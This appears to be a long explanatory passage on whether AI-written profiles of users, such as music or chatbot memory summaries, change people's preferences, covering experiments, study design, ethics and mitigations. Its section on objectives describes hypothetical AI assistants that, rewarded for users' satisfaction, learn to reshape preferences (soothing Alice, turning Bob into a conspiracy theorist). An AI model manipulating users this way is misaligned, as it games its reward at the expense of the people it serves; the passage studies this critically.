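*When Flexibility Is Stable* summarises two older free-choice experiments on how long the effects last. Changes in people's ratings of books held steady for half an hour in one, while changes in ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes in the other. Neither is very informative, because both used the design that Chen and Risen criticised. If these changes only reveal preferences that people already had, they could last as long as those preferences do.

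*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), a follow-up by Sharot and other colleagues, reports the longest-lasting effect. People rated holiday destinations before choosing between them, immediately afterwards, and two and a half to three years later. At the final rating, they still rated their chosen destinations higher than they had at first, and the researchers concluded that existing preferences could not explain this. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012), the study included 39 students, and choices made by a computer again had no effect.

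Other effects fade much sooner. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya and colleagues (2014) asked people in Singapore to choose between faces, then swapped their choices. Two weeks later, they found no difference between the ratings of swapped and unswapped faces. The Swedish political opinions fell between these extremes, and about half of the immediate shift remained after a week.

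People may think for years about a holiday they would like to take, and remind themselves each time that they chose it, but they have no reason to think about a stranger's face again. This could explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested it. If it does, a music profile might have a fairly lasting effect, because listeners return to the same choice every day. They can also reread the profile, whereas the participants in these experiments received the false information only once.

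### From one false answer to a profile

In these experiments, researchers misstated particular answers that people had given minutes earlier. A profile generalises from hundreds of choices made over months, which could make it either more or less influential.

Errors in a profile may be harder to notice than swapped photographs. A person can remember which photograph they pointed at, but few people remember what share of the songs they played last spring was jazz. If people miss two thirds of the swaps just after choosing, they may accept many small exaggerations in a profile.

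But a generalisation is easier to dismiss. People in the experiments had what looked like physical proof, such as the card they had supposedly chosen or a sheet with their own marks. A listener who reads "You prefer folk" sees no such proof and can remember the jazz they played that week. They also know their own taste much better than they know the faces of strangers. Kusev and colleagues cite a study by Somerville and McGowan in which children were more likely to notice when researchers swapped the chocolate they had chosen than the face they had chosen.

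People do not always notice a swap, even between familiar kinds of product. In a supermarket tasting that Johansson, Hall and Chater describe, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed fewer than half.

The false feedback also usually reversed what people had said, while most profiles are at least roughly right. The Swedish voters who saw a true summary of their answers hardly moved. The false feedback is therefore most like a profile with a serious mistake that the reader doesn't notice. An exaggeration such as "You are a devoted jazz fan" falls between a true summary and a reversal, and none of these experiments tested one.

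Another difference is whether people see the choice as their own. A computer's choice of holiday had no effect on people's ratings, but this result may not apply to an AI-written profile, which is presented as a report of what the reader has already chosen. The profile should influence readers more if they think of it as a record of their own behaviour than if they think of it as the software's opinion.

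### After the profile is gone

Users can delete ChatGPT's summary of them, but the summary may still affect them. In psychology, "belief perseverance" is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false.

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then admitted that they had decided the results in advance and at random. Those told they had done well still rated their own ability at the task higher than the others rated theirs. Observers kept similar beliefs about the person they had watched.

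One explanation is that people think of reasons for the result and still find them convincing after the result is gone. Someone told that they are good at judging the notes might recall how well they understand their friends. Similarly, a listener who reads "You prefer jazz" may think of jazz concerts they enjoyed, and will still remember them after deleting the profile.

In a second experiment, the researchers also explained how such beliefs can persist, and this generally removed people's mistaken beliefs about themselves. Users who delete a profile get no such explanation and aren't told that the profile was wrong, so someone who deletes it for privacy may still believe what it said.

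The task with the notes was new to people, so they had little else to judge their ability by. The Swedish participants who corrected a false political answer already had an opinion to return to, and a week later they were within two points of it on average. Deleting a profile should therefore work better for a listener who has loved jazz for decades than for one who discovered it last month.

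## How to test whether a profile changes preferences

To find out whether reading "You prefer jazz" changed the jazz listener's preferences, researchers need to know what the listener would have played without reading it. They can't observe that for one person, but they can randomly choose who sees a profile and compare the groups. To tell the five views apart, they also have to control what the service does with the profile, vary what people read, and measure more than ratings.

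### Separating reading from recommendations

A service can show people their profile or hide it, and it can use the profile to choose recommendations or leave it out. Assigning people at random to each combination produces four groups. These invented figures give the share of jazz in each group's plays a month later:

| | Profile not used for recommendations | Profile used for recommendations |
|---|---|---|
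| Profile hidden | 60% | 64% |
| Profile shown | 63% | 70% |

Both groups in the left-hand column get the same recommendations, so the 3-point difference between them comes from reading the profile. Nobody in the top row reads a profile, so the 4-point difference there comes from the recommendations. If the two effects added up, people in the last group would play 67% jazz. They play 70%, which suggests that reading the profile also makes people more willing to accept the jazz the service offers. Most users of the real products are in this last group, and researchers who studied only them could not tell how much each effect contributed to the extra 10 points.

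Hiding the profile means removing labels such as "From Running" and stopping a chatbot from mentioning what it has inferred. Keeping the profile out of the recommendations is harder, because most services also base recommendations on the listening log. If someone played more jazz after reading their profile, the service would soon recommend more jazz. Researchers could prevent this by fixing the recommendations in advance for everyone in the left-hand column. They should also give people in the hidden groups something else to read, so that all the groups spend about the same time on the task.

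*Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that used parts of this design. In it, 300 people in five groups used a web application to work on a personal goal. A language model wrote the help that four of the groups received. Among those four, the researchers separately varied whether the model got a list of the person's interests and whether the person could revise the result. The fifth group got a fixed version that covered the same techniques for changing behaviour. The researchers took all measurements at the end of the session, so the experiment could not show whether any effect lasted.

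In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied the information a chatbot had about participants without showing participants a profile, much like the top row of the table. The 266 participants either read a fixed statement on a controversial topic or debated the topic with a chatbot. For some of those who debated, the chatbot had personal information such as their occupation and a one-sentence self-description. People's opinions barely changed, though they shifted somewhat more when the chatbot had this information.

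### Changing one statement

Researchers can test whether seeing a profile changes people's preferences by comparing people who see one with people who don't. But a profile might have an effect because it flatters people or makes them feel watched, whatever preferences it describes. To test whether the content matters, researchers can alter profiles by changing one statement at random.

Suppose a group of listeners play piano trios and guitar trios about equally often. Half of them read "You often choose piano trios in the evening", and the other half read the same sentence with "piano" changed to "guitar". The rest of each profile stays as the system wrote it. Both halves read equally long and flattering texts, so if the first half later choose more piano music than the second, the sentence probably caused it. This test only works if the service doesn't use the altered sentence for recommendations,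 because otherwise the two halves would also get different music.

Having people read a profile once cannot show whether the person and the profile change each other over time. To test that, researchers would need to have the system rewrite some readers' profiles every week from their new plays, while other readers kept the original text. If a person and their profile became more alike, researchers would have to check which had changed. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people and the chatbot became more alike mainly because the chatbot changed.

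### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

It would be much easier to record what people play for a month, show them a profile and record another month, but the system writes the profile from the same noisy data that the researchers would use as their baseline. The free-choice experiments showed that noise in a measurement can look like a change of preference.

Suppose the listener plays 60% jazz in the long run, but the share varies between 50% and 70% from month to month. The service writes "You strongly prefer jazz" after any month above 65%. Such a month is unusually jazz-heavy, so the next will probably be closer to 60% whether or not the listener reads the description. A before-and-after comparison would make this drop look like the listener was defying the description.

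A profile that describes a trend can cause the opposite mistake. If someone has played more 1990s alternative rock each week, Spotify might tell them that they are starting to explore the genre. They would probably have played even more the following week anyway, but the increase would look like an effect of the description.

Listening data is noisy. In the Deezer study, Sguerra and colleagues counted any track played for more than 30 seconds, a common industry threshold, so a song playing in an empty room would count. They also found that a person's top 15 tracks were less stable over short periods than over long ones.

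Researchers could reduce the problem by giving the system only the odd-numbered weeks of a listening log and using the even-numbered weeks as the baseline. A chance burst of jazz in one week would then affect the profile or the baseline, but not both. Splitting the weeks would not remove trends, which affect both sets, so researchers would still need a randomly chosen group that saw no profile.

Different versions of a questionnaire can also produce different scores. Rahman and colleagues split a 57-question survey of values into three short forms so that nobody answered the same question twice. Average scores on the three forms differed by up to 0.37 points for some groups of values, about as much as the chatbots shifted people's priorities. If everyone had answered the forms in the same order, this difference could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. The researchers avoided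 this by varying the order and adjusting for differences between the forms.

### What to measure

Ratings are the weakest evidence. If people who read about piano trios rate them higher, the cause could be anchoring, or they may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews ways to deal with the second problem. The World Bank's Development Impact blog lists several, including having a different organisation follow up later and give another reason for its questions. Researchers can also ask participants what they think the study is about.

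Choices with real consequences are stronger evidence. Researchers could let each listener choose between a piano trio album and a guitar trio album, then send them the one they pick. They could also offer a menu with equal numbers of piano trio and guitar trio recordings and count how often people play each kind.

Related choices that the profile doesn't mention are an even better test, such as whether the listener would rather have a ticket to a film about a pianist or one about a guitarist. A listener who has come to think of themselves as a piano person has a reason to choose the film about the pianist, while merely remembering the sentence about evening music gives them little reason to.

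The strongest evidence would come from repeating all of these measurements weeks after removing the profile. The service should first restore its recommendations to what they were before the experiment, because otherwise the extra piano music people had played would lead it to keep offering them more. A few days would not be long enough. Although the shift in values after a chat with an AI had almost gone by the next task, Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment in which a single 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect on people's values four weeks later.

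The table gives each view's predictions for people who read the piano sentence, compared with people who read the guitar sentence:

| View | Rating of piano trios | Real choices | Related choices | Weeks after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People take on the description | Higher | More piano | More piano | At least part of the change remains |
| Person and description change each other | Higher | More piano, and still more after each new profile | More piano | Depends on how strong old habits are |
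| The description pulls only answers | Higher | No difference | No difference | Ratings return to normal |
| People push back | Lower or no different | Less piano | Less piano or no difference | Probably fades |
| The profile mostly informs | Higher only where it corrects a mistake | No difference | No difference | The corrected answer remains |

A profile may only shift people's answers toward what it says, or it may inform people about their preferences. Both explanations predict no change in choices, but researchers could tell them apart by comparing true and altered statements. If profiles inform people, a true statement should make their answers more accurate for a long time, and an altered one should have little effect because it doesn't fit what they know. If profiles only shift answers, an altered statement should shift answers about as much as a true one, and both effects should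 fade.

### How many people the test needs

The effect could be small, so the groups have to be large. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations. If listeners' jazz shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a difference of 4 points.

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that an experiment would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. As Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains, the true effect must then be 2.8 times its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. For two equal groups and the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, this gives:

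people per group = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a standardised effect (d) of 0.2 requires about 392 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. In their second kidney experiment, Chan and colleagues had about 65 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger.

With 392 people in each of the four groups (1,568 in all), researchers could detect an effect of 0.2 from reading the profile when the recommendations stayed the same. The 784 people who saw a profile, 392 in each half, could also be enough for the piano and guitar comparison.

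These figures assume that everyone reads the profile. If only half the people in the shown groups open it, an effect of 0.2 on readers becomes an average effect of 0.1, and the experiment needs four times as many people. Researchers can reduce this problem by putting the profile on a screen that everyone has to pass. Dropping everyone who didn't open it wouldn't solve the problem, because people who choose to read about themselves may differ from those who don't.

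A good baseline measurement reduces the number of people needed. If people's jazz shares before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier share cuts that number from 392 to 200 per group.

Testing whether reading and recommendations strengthen each other (an interaction) takes far more people than testing the average effect of reading (the main effect). Gelman shows that the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so the sample has to be 16 times as large. In the invented table, reading adds 3 points without matching recommendations and 6 points with them. The main effect is 4.5 points and the interaction is 3, so researchers would need nine times as many people to detect the interaction as to detect the main effect.

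An experiment that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant result. In Gelman's example, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect but only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When the interaction is significant, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

### When opposite reactions cancel out

A profile could influence most of its readers without changing the average. Suppose that 50% of people move towards the description by 0.2 standard deviations, 30% move away from it by 0.3, and 20% don't respond:

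0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = +0.01

The profile has changed the preferences of four in five people, but the average preference has barely changed. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 would take about 157,000 people per group, so a company that found no effect in a smaller test might wrongly conclude that its profiles were harmless.

If researchers could identify the three kinds of people beforehand, 784 people per group would be enough to detect the effects in this example, because each group would include about 392 people who follow descriptions and about 235 who defy them. No questionnaire sorts people that well. Researchers could still measure how readily people feel reactance, how sure they are of their taste, and how long they have had it, and then compare the profile's effect on people with high and low scores on each measure.

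Researchers should measure these traits well before anyone sees a profile. Asking people how much they dislike being told what to do, and then immediately telling them what they prefer, could provoke the defiance that the researchers want to study. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem and the opposite one, in which the treatment changes people's answers to questions asked after it. The paper describes an experiment in Kenya that tested whether campaign speeches about land worked better on people who felt insecure about their land. A random half of the participants were asked about land before the speech, and the other half afterwards.

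Blackwell and colleagues prove that none of these arrangements can show even the direction of such a difference without further assumptions. They consider an earlier survey less likely to influence people than questions asked just before the treatment, though they cite evidence that some of these influences last for weeks. For profiles, the safest arrangement is probably to survey people a month or more before they see the profile, with the important questions mixed with unrelated ones.

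Comparing readers who agree with their profile to those who don't is a poor test of whether the profile changed their preferences. As in the second kidney experiment, the two groups may already have differed before they read anything. Agreement also depends partly on how the profile has already affected the reader.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against any analysis that depends on something the treatment could have affected, including excluding people on that basis. In the first kidney experiment, Chan and colleagues excluded six repeat attempts and 17 people who could not report the statement they had read. That left 32 people who had read one statement and 59 who had read the other. If each statement was equally likely, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a hundred experiments.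 The researchers may have assigned fewer people to the smaller group's statement, or people who read that statement may have been more likely to be excluded. If exclusions caused the imbalance, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

Researchers could also test each person many times, as in the joke experiment. They could alter a different small statement each week and estimate how each reader responds, though they would have to mislead each person more often.

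Researchers should also check whether people become more or less alike, because this can change even when the average does not. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the average shift towards personal goals had disappeared by the last task. But by then, people who had talked to a chatbot differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

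### What a company can see without an experiment

A company that writes profiles could search its years of usage data for signs that the profiles influence people. It might find that after people start reading their profiles, they make a narrower range of choices, repeat the profile's words, or correct the profile less often. Any of these changes could mean that people are adopting the description, but they could also have other explanations.

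Choices can narrow because a service offers less variety or because someone has found what they like. Software that chooses for people can also narrow their choices while their tastes stay the same. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect*, a 2025 paper, reports that people's choices became less distinctive and less diverse when agents based on language models chose on their behalf. The result depended heavily on how the agents worked. In one comparison, personalised agents that made their choices as a batch scored about the same as people, while those that chose in sequence scored between 0.16 and 1.58 standard deviations lower. A company that changed its software when it introduced profiles could easily confuse the effects of the two changes.

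Repeated wording is hard to interpret because people with the same interests use the same words. A piano fan who types "trio" may not have picked it up from a profile. To account for this, Rahman and colleagues compared each person's written advice with their own chatbot's messages and with messages from someone else's conversation about the same dilemma. The overlap in words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher with their own chatbot's messages, so people did reuse some of its language. But the amount they reused did not explain how far their values shifted. A company could make the same comparison with profiles, using a stranger's profile as the control. This would test whether people picked up words from their profiles, but not whether the profiles changed their preferences.

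People may make fewer corrections because the profile has improved, because they have come to believe it, or because they have given up correcting it. A Spotify listener whose note had no visible effect, for example, has little reason to write another. The company's own accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right, since predictions also become more accurate when people's preferences shift towards them.

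A company could introduce profiles to randomly chosen users first and compare those users with the ones still waiting. It would lose little, since most companies release new features gradually anyway. Spotify tried its profiles in New Zealand before offering them in the United States, but comparing the two countries would not show the profiles' effect, because listeners in the two countries differ in many other ways.

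### Do studies of real conversations measure this?

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how an AI assistant might influence its users, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead them to make value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The study didn't measure whether a profile changes a user's preferences.

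The most common severe case, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the assistant wrote for them. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgments.

That last result is weak evidence about profiles. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone's preferences changed from one conversation to the next. They could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A listener who gradually came to love piano trios because of a profile would have no reason to complain. The researchers warn that finding no cases does not mean there were none.

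They were also asking a different question. They count a change in someone's behaviour as disempowering only if the person comes to believe something false or departs from their own values. A harmless new taste for piano trios would not qualify, though it would still be an induced preference change.

Two of their findings matter for monitoring profiles. When conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, those beliefs were often about the users' own identity and abilities, so an assistant may be able to distort how people see themselves without showing them a written profile. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Good ratings and few complaints are therefore poor evidence that a profile leaves people unchanged.

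### The ethics of altering a profile

People who see an altered profile read something about themselves that the researchers made up or know to be doubtful. If the experiment works, it also changes what some of them want. Researchers therefore need to get participants' consent, choose an altered statement that can do little harm, and explain the experiment fully afterwards.

The dating site OkCupid ran a similar test without asking its users. According to its post *We experiment on human beings*, it took pairs of people whom its software rated a 30% match and told them they were a 90% match. These pairs sent each other more first messages. The company told them the correct figure only after the experiment. Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) objected that the company had lied to its users, since it had promised to find them the most compatible partners. The possible harm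 was greater than that of listening to a few extra piano trios, because people may have spent evenings with someone they would otherwise have avoided.

Telling people everything in advance would spoil the test, because they would look for the false sentence. Researchers could instead ask them to agree beforehand that some statements may be inaccurate. That is more honest but could weaken the effect, since viewers of the sitcom seemed less influenced by a rating when they heard that the system was tentative. Rahman and colleagues compromised differently. They told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, explained its real purpose at the end, and let people withdraw their data.

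A low-stakes study can't include statements about health, politics, relationships, money or moral values, even though influence would matter most in these areas. It also can't include insults. Results for music may not carry over to more serious subjects, but researchers have to accept that limit.

To measure preferences weeks after removing a profile, researchers have to leave participants with a false belief until then. The experiment with Swedish voters had the same conflict between measuring lasting effects and telling participants the truth. When researchers do explain, they should point out the altered sentence, show the original, and describe how a belief can outlast its evidence, because a simple correction may not undo the false belief. The service should also delete the plays recorded during the experiment, or it may keep recommending music because of a made-up sentence.

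Researchers can avoid some of these problems by showing each person one of two true sentences, chosen at random. The same log supports both "You prefer jazz" and "You move between jazz and several other styles", and a company has to pick some wording anyway. If people who read the first sentence later choose more jazz than people who read the second, the wording has changed their choices without anyone lying to them. This test can't show how people respond to a wrong profile.

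## Which changes an assistant should avoid causing, and how to limit them

Before designers can limit the preference changes an assistant causes, they have to decide which ones they want to prevent. An experiment could show that reading "You prefer jazz" makes people play more jazz, but not whether that is a problem. Friends, radio stations and record shops also change people's taste in music, and few people object.

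An assistant could try to prevent every change it induces, only changes the person would reject on reflection, or only changes that are hidden or serve someone else. The jazz listener is an easy test for these options because little depends on what music they play. A harder test is an office worker who uses a chatbot mainly for work and reads in its memory summary, "You value career over family."

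### Preventing every induced change

Someone who asks a music service for songs, or a chatbot for help with emails, hasn't asked it to change what they care about. A company that aims to cause no change in people's preferences also doesn't have to judge which changes are good for them, a judgment it might make in its own favour. Researchers can also test whether the company has met that aim. Even tiny effects could matter, since the same wording may reach millions of people.

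This rule seems too strict in the jazz listener's case. If they read that they mostly play jazz, become curious about its history and end up enjoying more of it, the service has broken the rule. Even honestly answering a listener who asks what they play most might break it, because the answer could affect what they play next.

The rule seems to work better for the office worker. They use the chatbot mostly for work, so it has almost no evidence of how they rank work and family. If they believed the sentence and took a job with more travel, a weak inference would have changed something important. But the sentence might also shock them into leaving the office earlier, an induced change they might be glad of.

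### Preventing changes people would reject on reflection

People welcome many changes in what they want, and some pay teachers or therapists to help them change. According to the second position, a change is acceptable if the person would endorse it after learning how it came about and having time to think. The office worker's useful shock would be acceptable by this standard. The listener's extra jazz probably would be too, since most people wouldn't mind learning that a sentence had raised their share of jazz from 60% to 63%.

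But the profile may have changed the person who does the reflecting. Suppose the office worker takes the travelling job and, two years later, cares much more about their career. They now approve of the change, though it would have dismayed them at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

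Designers could require that a person approve of a change both before and after it happens, but that would rule out changes people can appreciate only afterwards, such as coming to love music that first sounded like noise. Also, an assistant can only predict what someone would think on reflection, not observe it, and if it acts on that prediction, it makes the decision for them.

### Preventing hidden or self-serving influence

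The third position is about how the influence works and who gains from it. People let friends and critics influence them partly because they can see it happening and ask about the motives behind it. A regulator could also apply this rule by asking what a company disclosed and how it profited, without a theory of what anyone really wants.

Suppose the music service chooses "You prefer jazz" over an equally accurate sentence because it pays lower royalties on some jazz recordings. According to this position, that choice is wrong even if the listener enjoys the music. It would not be wrong if the service had chosen the sentence because it seemed the best summary, although the effect on the listener could be the same.

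Under this position, it is also wrong for an employer to give its staff a chatbot designed to make them think of themselves as ambitious. But a chatbot with no such purpose could write the same sentence just because most of the office worker's chats were about work. Nobody would have hidden anything or profited, but the office worker could still take the travelling job because of a mistaken description.

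Openness may also protect people less than it seems to. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found that disclosing a default, the option people get if they don't choose another, did not weaken its effect. If profiles work similarly, a notice such as "This summary may influence you" would make the influence more honest without weakening it.

The best rule probably depends on what is at stake and how good the evidence is. For taste in music, ruling out hidden and self-serving influence seems enough, because a listener who tires of jazz can easily play something else. For claims about someone's values, designers should try not to cause any change, since the system often has little evidence and the person could lose years to a mistake. A person's endorsement on reflection may be the best account of what makes a change good, but it is a poor rule for software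 because nobody can measure it reliably.

### Why a better objective does not solve the problem

Developers often train AI systems to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores how much a person values each outcome. They usually assume that the person's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues instead let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They say an AI influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. For a profile, doing nothing would mean not showing it.

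In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. After three rounds the total is +100. A system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives in each round will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three rounds ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

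Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with every one:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person's at the start | It can hold people to preferences they have outgrown |
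| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's right now, ignoring the future | Some influence pays off at once, as with clickbait |
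| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't remove every reason to change them, as another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows. A man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

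We can't use the mathematics to tell good influence from bad either. If Bob's story were about something worthwhile instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same and the change might seem desirable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to treat changing preferences.

These results describe what training can reward. They are not evidence that today's AI systems that write profiles have learned to influence people. Spotify's engineers, for example, scored their profiles on qualities such as accuracy. But if a company tried ten wordings and kept the one after which people listened longest, it could select the wording that changed people most without intending to. Companies can reduce that risk by not using engagement to choose how they describe people.

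### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about agency

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values. One of them is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

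*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it wants its model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it should leave the decision to the user instead of acting on a guess about what they will eventually choose. By this standard, a chatbot could mention to the office worker that a deadline clashes with a school play, but it shouldn't plan their week as if they had already chosen the deadline.

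Mowshowitz also summarises new guidance that the model should adapt to a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. Newsroom America reports that the model should also not adopt a perspective merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes in detail the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives while also giving weight to their long-term flourishing. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". It considers flattery and manipulation corrosive, and paternalism and moralising disrespectful. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

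Both companies therefore give reflection an important role but want the user rather than the model to do it. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction. It doesn't solve Alice's problem, because earlier conversations or a profile may already have changed the preferences she relies on when she reflects. The documents also state aims rather than results, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet its aims.

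### What users want to control

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) examines how 18 regular ChatGPT users reacted to an AI's inferences about them. The researchers built a tool that drew inferences from each person's exported chats and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Participants rated a total of 215 inferences.

The 18 participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, and 4.8 for those that were neither. Some inferences were wrong. For example, the tool concluded that one participant was interested in acting after they had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business".

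Participants in the study wanted to see the evidence behind inferences about them, correct wrong inferences, restrict the use of accurate but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. They were mostly young people who knew a lot about AI, and the study measured their reactions, not whether their preferences changed. A person can feel comfortable with a profile and still adopt its description of them.

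### Asking before telling

Before showing someone a description, a service can ask them what they want. A music service could ask, "What would you like to hear more of?" A chatbot could ask the office worker how they want to balance work and family this year. A description will probably influence people less if they already have an answer, as the kidney experiments tentatively suggested. Steffel and colleagues also considered a similar protection, in which people put their own preferences into words before choosing.

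Asking about preferences can change them too. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated software interfaces and asked what they would keep or change. They suggested 332 changes. In later studies, questions and alternatives built into the interface prompted users to form preferences they did not yet have. A question about career and family could likewise lead someone to form a view on the spot and then stick to it.

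People's answers may also be wrong, as when office workers said urgency mattered most in deciding which emails they wanted help with. If a service asks about everything, people will stop answering carefully, so it makes more sense to ask about important values than about every musical style.

### Describing behaviour instead of character

An assistant could write "You played 14 jazz albums in March" instead of "You're a jazz lover". The first version lets readers decide what their listening means, and the date makes clear that it may not describe them in June. It also keeps some of the detail that is lost when a log is reduced to a trait.

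Users seem to care about this difference. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues complained that the system treated something she had mentioned once as a "large core memory". Monteiro and colleagues recommend keeping what a system has observed separate from what it has concluded, so that people can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

There is less evidence that the change of wording would protect people's preferences. The children who heard that they were tidy became tidier, but nobody tested the effect of a dated account of what they had picked up. The dispute over "voter" and "vote" is a reason not to expect much from small changes of wording. And if Bem is right that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, someone who reads "14 jazz albums" could still conclude that they love jazz.

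The number could also act as an anchor. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues studied whether different ways of displaying a predicted rating could reduce its influence on people's own ratings. In later experiments, they found no discernible bias from lists without ratings. A count of albums should influence people less than a rating such as "4.5 stars", but a list of albums without a count may be safer still.

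A description of exactly what someone did can be more embarrassing than one that names a vague trait. Few people would mind reading that they are "interested in health", but they might not want a page listing the symptoms they asked about on Tuesday night. Designers should therefore keep sensitive details behind a link.

### Showing ranges and counterexamples

A profile could also include a range and an exception: "Jazz made up 40% to 70% of your plays each month this year. In May you played more folk." If a description influences people by bringing matching memories to mind, an exception should remind them of times they chose something else. In the earlier calculation, the listener played more jazz because they took "You prefer jazz" to describe someone who plays only jazz. A range gives them less reason to change because their usual behaviour already falls within it.

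The evidence for this is only indirect, and counterexamples can also change people's preferences. Someone who reads about every exception may start to think of their taste as unusually varied and play less jazz. Designers should choose counterexamples by a fixed rule, such as the most-played style in the month with the least jazz. Otherwise the language model may pick whichever makes the best story. Counterexamples also make the profile longer, and people may stop reading before they reach them.

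### Correction and expiry

Letting people correct the profile may help them keep their own view of themselves, but they can only correct mistakes they notice. In the Swedish experiments on political opinions, false answers had little lasting effect when participants corrected them, but participants left about half of the false answers uncorrected.

Showing the evidence behind each statement should help people notice more mistakes. Participants in the ChatGPT study used the linked messages to decide what to correct. Corrections should also take effect immediately. At Spotify, they take effect only in the next version of the profile.

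People may also want to keep an accurate statement but limit who can use it. Monteiro and colleagues found that average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Such limits address the worry about influence that serves someone else, but reading the statement may still change the person's preferences.

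Giving statements in a description an expiry date can stop the system from treating a busy month at work as a lasting part of someone's character. Some participants wanted information that was useful for one task to disappear afterwards. But the system may also delete something useful, so a food allergy that the user asked it to remember should not expire in the same way as a guess about their ambitions. Expiry also does little if the system can write the same statement again from the same log. The system should require new evidence before rewriting it, preferably from choices that its own recommendations did not prompt.

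### Showing the profile only on request

A description on the home screen may influence people every day, while one on a settings page reaches them only when they look for it. In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, a listener who read "You prefer jazz" every week settled at 80% jazz when old habits were as strong as the profile's pull. If the same listener read it every fourth week, their share of jazz would eventually vary between about 67% and 70%.

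People who look up their own profile may also have less reason to push back. But fewer people will find mistakes if they have to look up their profile, and some may miss a description they would have enjoyed. One participant in the ChatGPT study compared the inferences to a journal and said they revealed patterns that the chat logs alone had not.

### Keeping other options in view

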